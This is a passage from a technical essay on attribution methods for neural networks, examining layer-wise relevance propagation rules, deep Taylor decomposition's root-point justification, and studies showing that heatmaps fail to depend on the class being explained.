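| 0-rule, bias in the denominator | 5 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 0-rule, bias left out | 3 | 0 | −2 | none | 1 |
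| Leave-one-out effects | 4 | 1 | −3 | none | 2 |

Neither version matches the removals. With the bias left out, x₂ gets no relevance, although setting it to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0. Bach and colleagues mention a third option, spreading the bias's share over the units below, but the bias is a constant and gives no basis for deciding how much each unit should get.

A bias can even absorb all the relevance. For example, in the darkness detector max(0, 1 − b), a black pixel contributes −1 × 0 = 0, so all the relevance goes to the bias.

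### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

The 0-rule can produce very large messages of opposite sign. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1 and the messages are 100 and −99. Messages cannot become arbitrarily large in this way if the 0-rule applies throughout a ReLU network, because a unit with a small activation then has a correspondingly small relevance. The alternatives to the 0-rule either dampen these large messages or give less weight to the negative contributions. In the formulas below, a superscript plus keeps a number if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, and a superscript minus does the same for negative numbers. Pᵢ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit i and Nᵢ the sum of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign.

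| Rule | Fraction of Rᵢ that unit j gets | Negative contributions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wᵢⱼaⱼ / zᵢ | Count the same as positive ones | Takes its proportional share |
| Epsilon | wᵢⱼaⱼ / (zᵢ + ε·sign(zᵢ)) | Count the same, but all messages shrink | Takes a share, and ε absorbs more |
| Gamma | (wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺)aⱼ / (Σₖ (wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)aₖ + bᵢ + γbᵢ⁺) | Count for less as γ grows | A positive bias counts for more |
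| Alpha-beta | α(wᵢⱼaⱼ)⁺/Pᵢ − β(wᵢⱼaⱼ)⁻/Nᵢ | Divide a separate amount, set by β | Shares in the amount that matches its sign |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator. In the example with contributions of 10 and −9.9, ε = 1 reduces the messages to about 9.1 and −9. However, most of the relevance is lost, and only 0.09 of the original 1 reaches the layer below. A very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

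The gamma rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ and keeps the total constant. Both this rule and the simplest form of the alpha-beta rule require non-negative activations in the layer below.

The alpha-beta rule distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, and conserves the total (biases aside) if α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions. Bach and colleagues originally added the two parts and required α + β = 1, with α = β = 1/2 as their example. At h₁, that choice would give x₃ half of the 6 points and x₁ and x₂ a quarter each, although x₃ is the only input that lowers h₁.

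The next table applies each rule to the lower layer of the small network, without biases, and keeps the 0-rule in the upper layer.

| Rule in the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.67 | 1.67 | −2.17 | 3.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.83 | 1.83 | −1.66 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 3.33 | −7.33 | 4 |

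With α = 1 and β = 0, x₁ and x₂ divide the 6 points of h₁ equally, and x₂ and x₃ divide the −2 points of h₂ in the ratio 2 to 1. The relevances of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 3, 5/3 and −2/3. The relevance of x₃ is still negative because x₃ helps to activate h₂, which lowers the score. But the rule leaves out the larger effect of x₃, which is to reduce h₁, and the benefit of x₁ reducing h₂. The gamma rule gives values between those of the 0-rule and those for α = 1 and β = 0, and it approaches the latter as γ grows. Every row except the epsilon row satisfies conservation exactly, but the relevance of x₃ ranges from −0.67 to −7.33.

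If the upper layer also uses α = 1 and β = 0, h₂ receives nothing, and the inputs get 2, 2 and 0. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that this choice can reverse signs at the output. Setting x₁ to zero makes the score −1, with contributions of 2 from h₁ and −3 from h₂. The rule then assigns the whole −1 to h₁, even though h₁ is the only unit that raised the score.

### Different rules in different layers

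Researchers often combine the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual composite scheme for image classifiers. These networks typically begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and end with fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The scheme uses the epsilon rule (or the 0-rule) in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. The input layer often gets its own rule, such as the flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs.

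The reasons are mostly practical. In a deep network, the slopes change erratically between very similar inputs, which is called gradient shattering. Because the 0-rule reproduces gradient times input, its heatmaps for such networks look like noise. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the epsilon rule for the upper layers because it drives the relevance of units with weak or contradictory inputs towards zero, which makes the heatmap sparser. They argue that in the convolutional layers it can be difficult to separate the positive and negative effects of individual pixels, and that favouring positive contributions assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead. Using the alpha-beta rule everywhere also gives clean heatmaps, but they barely change with the class being explained.

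The flat rule makes heatmaps coarser and easier to read. It only makes sense where each unit takes input from a small patch. The lower layer of the small network is fully connected, so the rule would give every input the same relevance, 1.33.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues noted that support for composite schemes had come from people looking at heatmaps, so they measured the benefit. They computed how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box people had drawn around the object, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. The composite scheme located objects better than a single rule did. To justify the measure, they covered either the object or the background with average colours, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more.

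This supports the measure on average, but not for every class. In an earlier study of Pascal VOC photographs, Samek and colleagues used almost the same ratio to find out whether a network relied on the background, and concluded that it did so much more for chairs and sofas than for aeroplanes and sheep. They treated relevance outside the box as a finding about the network, whereas the localisation test counts it as an error of the method. A heatmap that correctly showed a network's reliance on the living room around a sofa would therefore score badly on that test.

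Other rules did better in other comparisons. Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measured how quickly the class score fell on two large image collections. The epsilon rule did best, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did worst. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI (2020)* compared single and composite rules on a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Samek and colleagues report that using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout the network beat the composite schemes in that comparison. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one image classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one.

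If a task has an objective test of explanation quality, Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best. This is a sensible way to produce useful heatmaps, but it makes a pixel's relevance depend partly on which test the researcher chose. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) quotes advice from some of LRP's developers to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable", and concludes that the choice of rules is left to the user.

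### Relevance without removal

The algorithm doesn't remove anything, since it never sets an input or activation to zero or runs the network a second time. Bach and colleagues present this as an advantage over Taylor decomposition, which needs a second point besides the input. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey accordingly group LRP with methods that mainly require choosing what quantity to pass through the network, not with those that require defining what a feature's absence means.

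The difference is especially clear when a network multiplies activations. Some networks for text and other sequences contain gates, which are activations between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it gets through. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, giving 2. Setting either to zero removes the whole 2, so the two removals have the same effect. Samek and colleagues describe three propagation rules for this case, all of which conserve relevance. The first assigns all the relevance to the signal, the second splits it equally, and the third divides it in proportion to the two activations, 4 to 0.5. The first rule did clearly best in the comparisons they cite, yet it assigns the gate zero relevance, even though closing the gate would have blocked the signal.

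Researchers use counterfactual language when they interpret the relevance values. Bach and colleagues want contributions relative to a score of zero. In their 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues write that a decomposition explains what made the function "reach a certain value and not zero". In the small network, one can test this reading by removing inputs. With the 0-rule, it holds for the input (1, 2, 1). With α = 1 and β = 0 in the lower layer, it fails for the same input, because x₁ has a relevance of 3 but removing it lowers the score by 5. Defending the counterfactual reading of such values requires an argument from outside the algorithm, and the usual argument derives the propagation rules from root points of the individual units.

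## Whether root points justify the relevance scores

Deep Taylor decomposition is the most detailed attempt to derive propagation rules from root points. Montavon and colleagues proposed it in a 2015 preprint and revised it for a 2017 journal article. They thought the existing LRP rules worked well, but that there was no strong theoretical justification for choosing one over another.

### A Taylor expansion at a root

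The 2017 article starts with a case where relevance clearly measures the effect of removal. Suppose the score is a sum of separate non-negative functions, one for each pixel, and each pixel has a deactivated value at which its function is zero. Deactivating a pixel then lowers the score by the value of that pixel's term. Montavon and colleagues point out that such functions are usually too simple for real data, because networks combine pixels.

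A Taylor expansion makes a more complicated function look like a sum. It takes the value of the function at some nearby point x̃ and adds slope times distance for each input:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ sᵢ(x̃)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε.

Here sᵢ(x̃) is the slope for input i at x̃, and ε is the error of the straight-line approximation. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero, so the terms in the sum divide the score among the inputs, apart from ε. Montavon and colleagues define these terms as the relevances.

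Their illustration is a photograph of a building, and the root is the same photograph with the building blurred. The two images differ only in the building, so the trees and sky get no relevance. A good root removes whatever made the score positive and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original, so that the expansion remains valid. The 2017 article concedes that in large networks the nearest root, which seems to fit this description, often looks identical to the original image, as adversarial examples do. Finding it also takes a slow search that may fail.

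Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one unit at a time. The full argument has five premises:

1. A class score of zero means that the object is absent.
2. A good root removes the object and changes little else.
3. The first-order Taylor terms at the root are the relevances.
4. One can repeat this step for every hidden unit, using a separate root for each.
5. Near the actual input, a hidden unit's relevance equals its activation times a constant factor.

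The last premise is necessary because a hidden unit's relevance also depends on the layers above it. If the factor is constant, the relevance is zero wherever the activation is zero, so finding roots of the activation is enough.

### How a search direction becomes a propagation rule

Take a unit with activation h = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b), and suppose that it is on and that its relevance is also h. Start at the actual input and move in a straight line, x̃ = x − tv, where v is the search direction. The activation reaches zero at t = h / Σₖ wₖvₖ. The slopes are just the weights, so the Taylor term for input i is

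Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ)h.

A constant factor in front of h would multiply every term equally and leave the fractions unchanged. Each search direction therefore gives a propagation rule that conserves relevance and can be applied without calculating the root. The supplement to the 2015 preprint derives four rules this way.

| Rule | Direction vᵢ | Input i's share is proportional to | Allowed inputs |
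|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | xᵢ | wᵢxᵢ | Any range that includes zero |
| w²-rule | wᵢ | wᵢ² | All real numbers |
| z⁺-rule | xᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | wᵢxᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | Non-negative numbers |
| zᴮ-rule | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢ > 0, xᵢ − uᵢ if wᵢ < 0 | wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) or wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) | Numbers between lᵢ and uᵢ |

The w²-rule follows the direction of steepest descent, which leads to the nearest root. The z⁺-rule shrinks the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion and leaves the others unchanged. When the shrunken inputs reach zero, only negative contributions remain, so the unit must have switched off by then. For non-negative inputs, the z⁺-rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The zᴮ-rule is for pixels, whose lowest and highest possible values are lᵢ and uᵢ. It moves a pixel towards lᵢ if its weight is positive and towards uᵢ if its weight is negative. The z⁺ and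 zᴮ derivations require biases of zero or below, because a positive bias could keep the unit on along the whole path.

The w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules never produce negative relevance if the score is positive. Montavon and colleagues consider this desirable and call a heatmap consistent if it is conservative and non-negative. They acknowledge that this assumes a model without contradictory evidence. But an input with a negative weight can lower a unit's activation, and a consistent heatmap cannot show that.

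### The two-digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on a network for which a score of zero does mean absence. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. They trained the network to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if it did not, with digits from 4 to 9 as distractors. The network had 400 hidden units and no positive biases, and its output was the sum of the hidden activations.

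They compared heatmaps from four methods: the squared slopes, the two deep Taylor rules (the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule), and a Taylor expansion of the whole network at the nearest point where the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value. All four put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the squared slopes also highlighted the empty border of the image, and the whole-network expansion lost a large part of the score to ε. The two deep Taylor rules conserved the score exactly. Their heatmaps were blurred, and only those of the zᴮ-rule lined up well with the digits.

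A second network had another layer of hidden units, so the upper-layer relevances were no longer simple functions of the activations below. Montavon and colleagues tried two methods, one that trained an extra model to predict each unit's relevance from the activations below it, and one that assumed the constant factor and trained nothing. Both gave heatmaps of similar quality, whereas the whole-network expansion had become noisy.

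This is some evidence that the constant factor is a harmless shortcut in a small network, but weak evidence for the root-point interpretation. The rules guarantee conservation and non-negative relevance whatever the roots look like, and the rest was judged by eye. The experiment did not test whether the digit was missing at the roots, or whether erasing the highlighted pixels brought the score to zero. The zᴮ-rule's roots also do more than erase, since a unit with negative weights on the dark background has a root at which those background pixels are lighter.

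The supplement also compares deep Taylor heatmaps with those of earlier LRP rules. The LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, although the best settings differed between networks. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for these advantages to future work, so at that point the theory did not account for some strengths of the rules it was meant to explain.

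### Every division has a root

The unit h₁ in the three-input network shows how much the relevances can vary with the choice of root. Its inputs are (1, 2, 1), its weights are (2, 1, −1), and its activation is 3. At every root in the table below, h₁ is exactly zero, and the relevances for each root add up to 3.

| Root point | How to reach it | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Shrink all the inputs (0-rule) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
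| (0.25, 0.5, 1) | Shrink x₁ and x₂ in proportion (z⁺-rule) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5, 1.5) | Go to the nearest root (w²-rule) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1, 2) | Use the zᴮ-rule with limits of 0 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 4) | Raise x₃ only | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (−0.5, −1, −2) | Match the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Removing x₃ raises h₁ from 3 to 4, so its leave-one-out effect on this unit is −1. The relevance of x₃ ranges from −3 to 3 across the six rows and is positive in three of them, which would imply that x₃ helps activate the unit.

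The relevance of 0.5 for x₃ in the third row correctly measures the effect of raising x₃ to 1.5, its value at that root, which lowers h₁ from 3 to 2.5 when the other inputs stay the same. It does not measure the effect of removing x₃. As long as the unit stays on, each Taylor term is the effect of replacing one input with its value at the root. Choosing a root therefore means choosing a replacement value for every input, on the condition that the effects add up to the activation.

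The same freedom exists in any unit that is on and has no zero weights. Choose any numbers rᵢ that add up to h, and define a point with the coordinates

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ/wᵢ.

The sum inside the unit at this point is Σᵢ wᵢx̃ᵢ + b = h − Σᵢ rᵢ = 0, so the point is a root. Its Taylor terms are wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = rᵢ, the numbers chosen at the start. So exactly one root produces each division that satisfies conservation.

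Even the divisions that Montavon and colleagues gave as examples of explaining nothing can be derived from root points. For h₁, the root (0.5, 1, 2) gives equal shares, and the root (−0.5, 2, 1) gives everything to x₁. Having a root is therefore no reason to prefer a rule. Any reason has to come from what makes one root better than another.

### Restrictions on the roots

Some of these roots are clearly unsuitable, because a ReLU activation cannot be −2 and a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Montavon and colleagues' main defence is that the range of possible inputs narrows the choice of root, and in one important case leaves only one. If a unit adds up non-negative activations with positive weights and no bias, its sum is zero only when every activation is zero. The relevances then equal the contributions, which are also the leave-one-out effects. Their two-digit network has an output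 of this kind, so the step from the output to the hidden units is well justified.

Negative weights remove this uniqueness, because one input can now cancel another. The first five roots in the table are all non-negative. The nearest non-negative root of h₁ is (0, 1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1.22, while the root of the z⁺-rule is 1.68 away. A preference for near roots would therefore favour the w²-rule here, although Montavon and colleagues recommend the z⁺-rule for non-negative inputs. They search along a particular line because the nearest root within a restricted range can be difficult to find. That is a good reason to use a line search, but it doesn't make the resulting root a better description of removal.

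A stricter condition, closer to the idea of removal, is that the root may only move inputs towards zero. For h₁, this means 2x̃₁ + x̃₂ = x̃₃, with x̃₁ and x̃₃ between 0 and 1 and x̃₂ between 0 and 2. The relevances of x₁ and x₂ then lie between 1 and 2, and that of x₃ lies between −1 and 0, so x₃ can no longer receive positive relevance. But infinitely many roots remain. The root (0.5, 0, 1) gives (1, 2, 0) and the root (0, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 0), so the condition does not determine which of x₁ and x₂ is more relevant.

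Choosing the nearest of the reducing roots leaves a single root, (0, 1, 1), which gives relevances of 2, 1 and 0. None of the four rules gives these relevances, and they also differ from the leave-one-out effects of 2, 2 and −1.

For pixels, the range excludes impossible roots and also affects the relevances, because the zᴮ-rule uses its limits in the calculation. With limits of 0 and 3, each input of h₁ gets a relevance of 1. Raising the upper limit to 10 changes the relevances to 0.46, 0.46 and 2.08, although the unit and its input are the same. x₃ now gets the largest share because the rule compares its value of 1 with the raised upper limit.

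LRP's developers later relied more on the type of layer to choose the roots, as in the composite schemes. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf say that the properties behind this choice, such as the entanglement of the activations, are vague, and they conclude that there is no principled way to choose the roots. The type of layer does matter for a useful heatmap, but these properties concern the quality of the explanation and do not show what the network's input would look like without the object.

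More recent work chooses settings by testing them. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) compared settings on three image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high or γ too low. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) optimises the choice of root. Both are reasonable ways to improve an explanation, but if a test of faithfulness selects the rule, that test supports the rule's relevances and the root derivation adds little support.

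### Separate roots for separate units

A further problem appears even if each unit has a suitable root. Suppose the network with three inputs adds its hidden activations instead of subtracting one from the other, so the score is h₁ + h₂ = 3 + 2 = 5. Montavon and colleagues prove that their rules are consistent for this kind of network. The output's root is the point where both hidden activations are zero, so h₁ receives a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of 2.

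The w²-rule then uses the root (0, 1.5, 1.5) for h₁ and the root (1.67, 1.33, 0.33) for h₂. At the first root, h₁ is zero but h₂ has risen to 3, so the score is 3. At the second, h₂ is zero but h₁ has risen to 4.33, and the score has also risen to 4.33. The only non-negative input with a score of zero is (0, 0, 0), which the w²-rule doesn't use for either unit.

| Method, for the score h₁ + h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
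|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule | 2.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule | 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0-rule | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Under the w²-rule, x₁ is the most relevant input, although removing x₂ lowers the score four times as much as removing x₁. The building example compares one photograph with one altered version of it. Deep Taylor decomposition instead compares the input with a different altered input for each hidden unit, so the total does not describe a single change to the input. Readers who think the heatmap shows what must disappear for the score to reach zero are assuming that the hidden units share a root point, which they may not.

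### Roots and linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf examined the Taylor step when it runs through several layers. In a ReLU network, slopes are constant within each linear region and jump at its borders. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input, or on that region's border with the slopes taken from the input's side.

A point can therefore be a zero of the function without being a valid root. If h₁ has a bias of −1.5, its activation for the input (1, 2, 1) is 1.5. At (0, 0, 0) the activation is zero, but the unit is below its threshold, so its slopes are zero too. An expansion at that point gives every input a relevance of zero and leaves the 1.5 unexplained. Montavon and colleagues required non-positive biases so that the origin would be a root, but this example shows that the requirement doesn't guarantee a valid one.

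The objection does not apply to every part of their derivation. For a single unit, their supplement uses the first point on the line from the input to the origin where the unit's output reaches zero. In this example that point is (0.5, 1, 0.5), where the unit is about to switch off, and the expansion gives relevances of 1, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5 as they should. The difficulty is greater in a deep network, where moving towards this point may switch other units on or off.

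Sixt and Landgraf prove that when the expansion is done layer by layer, the root for a hidden layer must still stay within the linear region of the part of the network above it. The propagation rules don't ensure that roots stay inside these regions, even though splitting the network into simpler functions was meant to make suitable roots easier to find.

They then distinguish between roots that stay fixed when the activations change slightly and roots that move with them. With fixed roots, the layer-by-layer expansion has the same result as a single one:

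R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient at x × (x − x̃), separately for each input.

If the root is zero and has no relevance, the formula gives gradient times input, as the 0-rule does. Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient. But the formula has one input root for the whole network. If every hidden unit keeps its own input root, as in the example with h₁ + h₂, the same calculation gives a sum of such products, one for each unit. That sum can differ from gradient times input even when all the hidden-layer roots are fixed. In the abstract of a later thesis, Sixt (2024) describes deep Taylor decomposition as either under-constrained or equivalent to gradient times input. The separate input roots make the theory less constrained than that description suggests.

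Letting the root move with the input adds another free choice, as the original network with y = 2h₁ − h₂ shows. If the upper layer uses the z⁺-rule, h₁ receives the entire score of 4. This corresponds to a root that lowers h₁ from 3 to 1 and keeps h₂ at 2. If this root is fixed, the relevance of h₁ near this input is 2(h₁ − 1). If the root instead always lowers h₁ to half of h₂, the relevance is 2h₁ − h₂. Both formulas give 4 for the actual input.

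The next step down uses the slopes of the relevance, which differ between the fixed and moving versions. If we shrink the inputs proportionally to reach the next root, x₁, x₂ and x₃ receive relevances of 2.67, 2.67 and −1.33 in the fixed version, and 5, 2 and −3 in the moving version. The two versions have the same network and hidden relevances, and differ only in how the root would have moved if the activations had been different. Sixt and Landgraf show that the way roots move can influence the result arbitrarily, so a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

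The example also contradicts the assumption of a constant factor. With h₂ held at 2, the relevance of h₁ is 4 when h₁ is 3, which is 1.33 times the activation. When h₁ is 2, the relevance is 2 and the factor is 1. When h₁ is 1, the relevance and the factor are both zero. The factor therefore changes over the range between the actual activation and the root. Montavon and colleagues' derivation does not show that the factor stays nearly constant as far as the root, although their description of it as only weakly dependent on the activations may be a fair approximation in some networks. A separate problem is that their version without extra training requires the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that explanations from this family of rules do not depend on the later layers' parameters.

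### A test of the actual roots

Propagation rules normally leave the roots implicit, so Sixt and Landgraf calculated them. They built an untrained network with ten inputs, three layers of ten ReLU units, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs on which the output was above 0.1 and calculated the roots for the 0-rule, the gamma rule, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule. Their code reproduced the relevances of a widely used software library to within 0.00000001.

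For each root, they compared the network's gradient there with its gradient at the actual input. Points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, but points in different regions can also have equal gradients by coincidence, so the test is lenient. If the theory's assumption were correct, every root would pass. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% passed, and none of the other three rules reached 100%.

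Sixt and Landgraf also counted roots at which the network's output was exactly the same as for the actual input. They expected none, but the gamma rule produced 13.85%. This figure is harder to interpret because an unchanged output is not a failure for a unit that is off. Such a unit has no relevance to distribute, and the actual input already serves as its root. They do not say how many of the 13.85% come from such units. If they also counted these units in the first test, the pass rate of 38.70% would be too high.

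The test was meant to refute the claim that the roots always lie in the right region, and a single network is enough to do that. It doesn't measure how often the roots fail in trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. A failed root shows that the Taylor expansion does not explain why a heatmap would be right, though the heatmap may still be right.

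Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which has no sharp corner, would avoid linear regions. One could then choose a root anywhere, but the first-order terms would no longer be exact. Each further layer adds a higher derivative, up to the nth derivative in a network with n layers, and it is unclear how these terms behave. Sixt and Landgraf see no solution to the problems they found and suggest other approaches, including methods that test which information one can delete without changing the output.

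### What a score of zero means

The argument so far depends on the assumption that bringing the score to zero amounts to removing the object. That assumption was reasonable in the two-digit experiment because Montavon and colleagues trained the network to output zero when the target digit was absent. But they also applied deep Taylor decomposition to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large photograph classifiers with a softmax output, for which a class score of zero has no fixed meaning.

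Suppose the network with three inputs has two classes, with a score of 2h₁ − h₂ = 4 for "cat" and −h₁ + 2h₂ = 1 for "dog". Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the cat score zero, so the actual input is itself a root point. A Taylor expansion around that point gives each of the three inputs zero relevance, even though the network still assigns "cat" a probability of 95%.

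The amount added to both scores can vary with the input. If we add 4x₃ to each, their difference stays the same for every input, and so do the probabilities. But the cat score's slope in x₃ rises from −3 to 1, so x₃ changes from evidence against the cat to evidence for it. The table shows the effect on the 0-rule's relevance scores.

| Quantity explained | Value | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
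| Cat score | 4 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Dog score | 1 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat score after adding 4x₃ to both scores | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat score minus dog score, before or after | 3 | 9 | 0 | −6 |

Removal has the same problem as root-finding here. Setting x₃ to zero raises the original cat score by 3 but lowers the altered one by 1. Measuring an effect with a real intervention does not help if the measured quantity is partly arbitrary.

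An alternative, shown in the last row, is to explain the difference between two class scores. Anything added to both scores cancels, and a difference of zero means the two classes are equally probable. Explaining the difference also changes which inputs are relevant. In the table, x₂ has a relevance of 2 for each class but 0 for the difference. Setting x₂ to zero lowers both scores by 2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a relevance of 0 better explains why the network preferred "cat".

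With more than two classes, one has to decide what to compare the chosen class with. The runner-up is one option. Another is the log-odds, which compares class c with all the others together:

y_c − ln Σₖ≠c exp(yₖ).

This is also unaffected by anything added to every score, and it is zero when class c has a probability of exactly one half.

Neither choice restores the original idea of a root as an image without the object. The cat and dog scores can be equal for a picture that contains both animals or neither. Explaining a difference also leaves open which of the many points where it is zero should serve as the root.

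## Whether relevance depends on the class being explained

If relevance shows what would eliminate a particular score, it must depend on that score. In the three-input network, removing x₁ lowers the cat score by 5 but raises the dog score by 4, so no single heatmap can describe its effect on both classes. Researchers check for this dependence by explaining a second class for the same image, or by randomizing the weights of the layers that compute the score.

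### Heatmaps that stayed the same

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to three ImageNet classifiers, using the z⁺-rule in every layer above the first. For each image, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

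In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues changed the network instead of the class. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. The gradient's heatmap changed a great deal. The heatmap from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, hardly changed. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had kept these heatmaps identical when the early layers were random, but confirmed that randomising the last layer left them unchanged.) Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs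 neither a trained network nor labels.

With gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input reproduces the image in the heatmap regardless of the gradients. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero, a change that the outline alone doesn't show.

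### Why positive shares lose the class

Sixt and colleagues traced the similarity of heatmaps across classes to the propagation rule itself. This is more convincing than the cause Gu and colleagues proposed, that the active units and the pixels selected in the pooling layers are the same for every class. Their proposal can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient passes through the same units and its heatmaps change with the class.

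For a given input, the z⁺-rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below in fixed, nonnegative proportions. These proportions form a matrix with one column for each upper unit. Propagating relevance through several layers means multiplying by several such matrices.

With the z⁺-rule in both layers, the small network does distinguish its classes. As before, the cat score passes through h₁ and is split equally between x₁ and x₂. The dog score passes through h₂, and the three inputs receive 0%, 67% and 33% of it. Now suppose that three more layers of two units each sit between h₁ and h₂ and the class scores, and that the rule splits relevance there according to these matrices (a semicolon separates the rows):

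C = [0.4 0.8; 0.6 0.2], B = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7], A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6].

The cat's relevance starts entirely in the first of the two top units and the dog's entirely in the second.

| Stage | Cat: first unit, second unit | Dog: first unit, second unit | Difference in the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| After C | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.20 |
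| After A | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.06 |

After the last step to the inputs, the cat's heatmap values are 27.5%, 57.5% and 15%, and the dog's are 30.5%, 56.5% and 13%, so three layers have removed nearly all of the difference between the two heatmaps.

Each matrix multiplies the gap between the classes by the difference between the two numbers in its top row. If all the proportions are positive and each column adds up to 1, that difference is smaller than 1, so the gap can only shrink. The 0-rule has no such limit because its proportions can be negative or greater than 1. In the original small network, for example, it splits the dog score between h₁ and h₂ in the proportions −3 and 4.

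The columns of the product ABC = [0.55 0.61; 0.45 0.39] are nearly parallel. If they were exactly parallel, the matrix would have rank one, and any relevance entering at the top would produce the same pattern at the bottom, scaled by some factor. Rescaling the heatmap for display would remove that factor. Sixt and colleagues proved that an endless product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Intuitively, each new column is a positive mixture of the old ones, so the columns lie in a cone that keeps narrowing.

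Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't show how close a particular one gets. In simulations, convergence was exponentially fast. Convolutional layers slow it down because each unit mixes information from only a small patch. When a patch is a single location, convergence happens separately at each location in the image.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small six-layer network. They compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that failed scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They also started the backward pass from two unrelated random relevance vectors and checked whether these became parallel as they moved toward the input. In the six-layer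 network with α = 1 and β = 0, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999, where 1 means exactly parallel.

| Method | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, Excitation Backpropagation | Failed | Non-negative matrices |
| LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 | Failed | Converges in practice despite some negative entries |
| PatternAttribution, which estimates each unit's signal from data | Failed | Converges in practice, without a proof |
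| Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, RectGrad | Failed | Discard negative or small values on the way down |
| LRP with the 0-rule | Passed | Equals gradient times input |
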